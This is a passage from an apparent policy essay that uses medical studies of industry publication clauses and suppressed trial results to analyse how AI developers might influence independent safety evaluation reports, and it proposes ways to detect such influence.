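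### What medicine has learned about publication clauses

The AI cases are too few to show how often a publication clause changes a report, but medicine has much more evidence. Drug companies have long paid university doctors to test their products under contracts that set out who owns the data and who may publish. Before a trial starts, an ethics committee receives the written plan, or protocol, which often describes these terms. Researchers can therefore compare what the parties agreed with what they told readers years later.

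*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) examined the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994 and 1995. Forty protocols (91%) constrained the investigators' right to publish. In 22 of the 44 trials, the company owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the resulting articles mentioned these constraints. In 16 trials the company could also see the data as they accumulated, and in 16 others it could stop the trial at any time and for any reason.

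Forty-four protocols from one city is a small sample, but Kasenda and colleagues (2016) found much the same on a larger scale. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* covers 647 trials with industry involvement that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. The protocols of 456 trials mentioned an agreement on publication. In 393 of these, the company could veto manuscripts or at least review them, and only 39 described an agreement with no constraints. As with the terms of service in *Silent Updates*, the count of 393 combines a strong restriction, the veto, with a far less dangerous one, the right to comment.

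More worryingly, of 268 published articles on trials whose agreements the researchers could read, 197 did not mention the agreement. In 25 cases the authors' statements suggested that they had been free to publish, but 18 of the protocols contained restrictions. Some of these authors may have meant only that nobody had interfered, but a reader would still have been misled about the company's power to interfere.

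Universities can refuse such clauses, and many say they do. Mello and colleagues (2005), in *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*, surveyed research administrators at 122 American medical schools and received 107 replies. More than 85% said their office would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish the results. They disagreed much more about less obvious forms of control:

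| Clause | Would allow | Would not allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sponsor may write the first draft | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| The sponsor may insert its own statistical analysis | 24% | 47% | 29% |
| Investigators may not share data with outsiders after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |

An AI evaluator could easily make the same mistake of refusing a veto but accepting a clause that has nearly the same effect. A developer that supplies the logs, chooses the summary statistics and drafts the description of its own safeguards may not need the right to approve the final text in order to influence it. Even a good contract does not rule out later disputes, and 17% of the administrators had dealt with one over control of data or access to it in the previous year. The survey records what administrators said they would accept, but they may have signed less principled terms when a large grant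 was at stake.

None of these three studies shows that a clause changed a particular result. In *"He who pays the piper calls the tune"*, McCrabb and colleagues (2021) came closer by directly asking researchers from 208 published trials on subjects such as smoking, diet and exercise. Half replied, and 18% of those reported at least one of seven kinds of suppression by a funder. The most common, reported by 9%, was a funder's reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable.

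Governments fund much of this research, and the survey found no strong link between suppression and the type of funder, which suggests that public institutes may also have reasons to bury results. But 18% of 104 people is only about 19 researchers, too few to distinguish governments from companies with any confidence. The true rate among similar authors could be from about 12% to 27%, before allowing for the half who did not reply. The survey also left out any trial that a funder suppressed completely, because its sample came from published papers.

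*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the published literature. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36, 22 were unpublished, 11 were published in a way that made the outcome look positive, and three were published as failures. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that nearly every trial had succeeded. The comparison measures this distortion without relying on anyone to admit to it, but it does not show who was responsible, since investigators and journal editors also prefer positive results.

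### What carries over to AI

Sponsors have the same main sources of power in drug trials and AI safety research. A drug company holds the data and decides which doctors to hire for the next trial, while an AI developer holds the model and the logs and decides which evaluators to invite back. An evaluator that offends the developer may lose access to unreleased models it cannot get anywhere else, whereas a doctor who offends one drug company can look for work with another that makes a similar drug.

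Medicine also has safeguards that AI testing mostly lacks. Many trials now have to appear in a public registry before the first patient enrols, so people can notice when results are missing. A regulator also receives the full results before it approves a drug. AI evaluators rarely announce a test in advance, and no US agency routinely receives their full results. An AI report can therefore be withheld unnoticed much more easily than the results of a drug trial, and suppression may be more common in AI testing than the rates found in medicine suggest.

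Publication delays also matter more in AI than in medicine. Doctors may prescribe the same drug for decades, so a trial published two years late can still help millions of patients. A clause that delays a report on an AI model by two years can make the report worthless, because most customers will have stopped using the model by then.

The problem might also be less serious in AI, for two reasons. First, almost anyone can repeat a test on a released model for a modest sum, whereas repeating a drug trial takes years and thousands of patients. Second, AI developers can better justify some of their redactions. A company usually patents a new drug, which means publishing its formula, so a trial report seldom reveals a valuable secret, but a report on an AI safeguard easily can. Some of what would look like suppression in a medical journal is therefore legitimate protection in an AI report, and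 the medical studies are of little help in distinguishing the two.

### Detecting each kind of influence

Different evidence is needed for each way in which a developer can affect a report:

| Influence | What readers can see now | What would reveal more |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of secrets | Marked redactions, if the contract allows marking | Someone who has read both versions |
| Delay | The dates of testing and publication, if the evaluator gives them | A public log of when each draft went to the developer |
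| Approval of the text | At most, a note that the developer had this right | The evaluator's first draft |
| Self-censorship | Nothing, unless the evaluator admits it | Anonymous surveys, or tests by people who do not need early access |

Evaluators could, with little effort, make wording changes detectable by filing each draft with a neutral party on the day the developer receives it. A researcher bound by the same confidentiality terms could later compare a sample of drafts with the published reports. Suppose "the monitor failed in 12 of 40 trials" in a draft becomes "the monitor did not perform consistently" in the published report. The edit removes no secret and leaves no redaction mark, but readers no longer learn the failure rate. If such changes nearly always favoured the developer, they would be hard to explain as corrections of errors.

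An anonymous survey like McCrabb's might reveal self-censorship that comparing drafts would miss, because the evaluator would already have softened the first draft. So few people evaluate unreleased models that a careless survey would identify them. A university should therefore run the survey and publish only totals. The survey should also include people who have left the field, since they have less to lose.

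Researchers who do not need early access could provide another check by repeating published tests after release. If their results were regularly less favorable to the model than those of the developers' invited evaluators, that would suggest the invited evaluators were too lenient. But both groups would have to test the same version of the model, and at present no outsider can confirm that they did.
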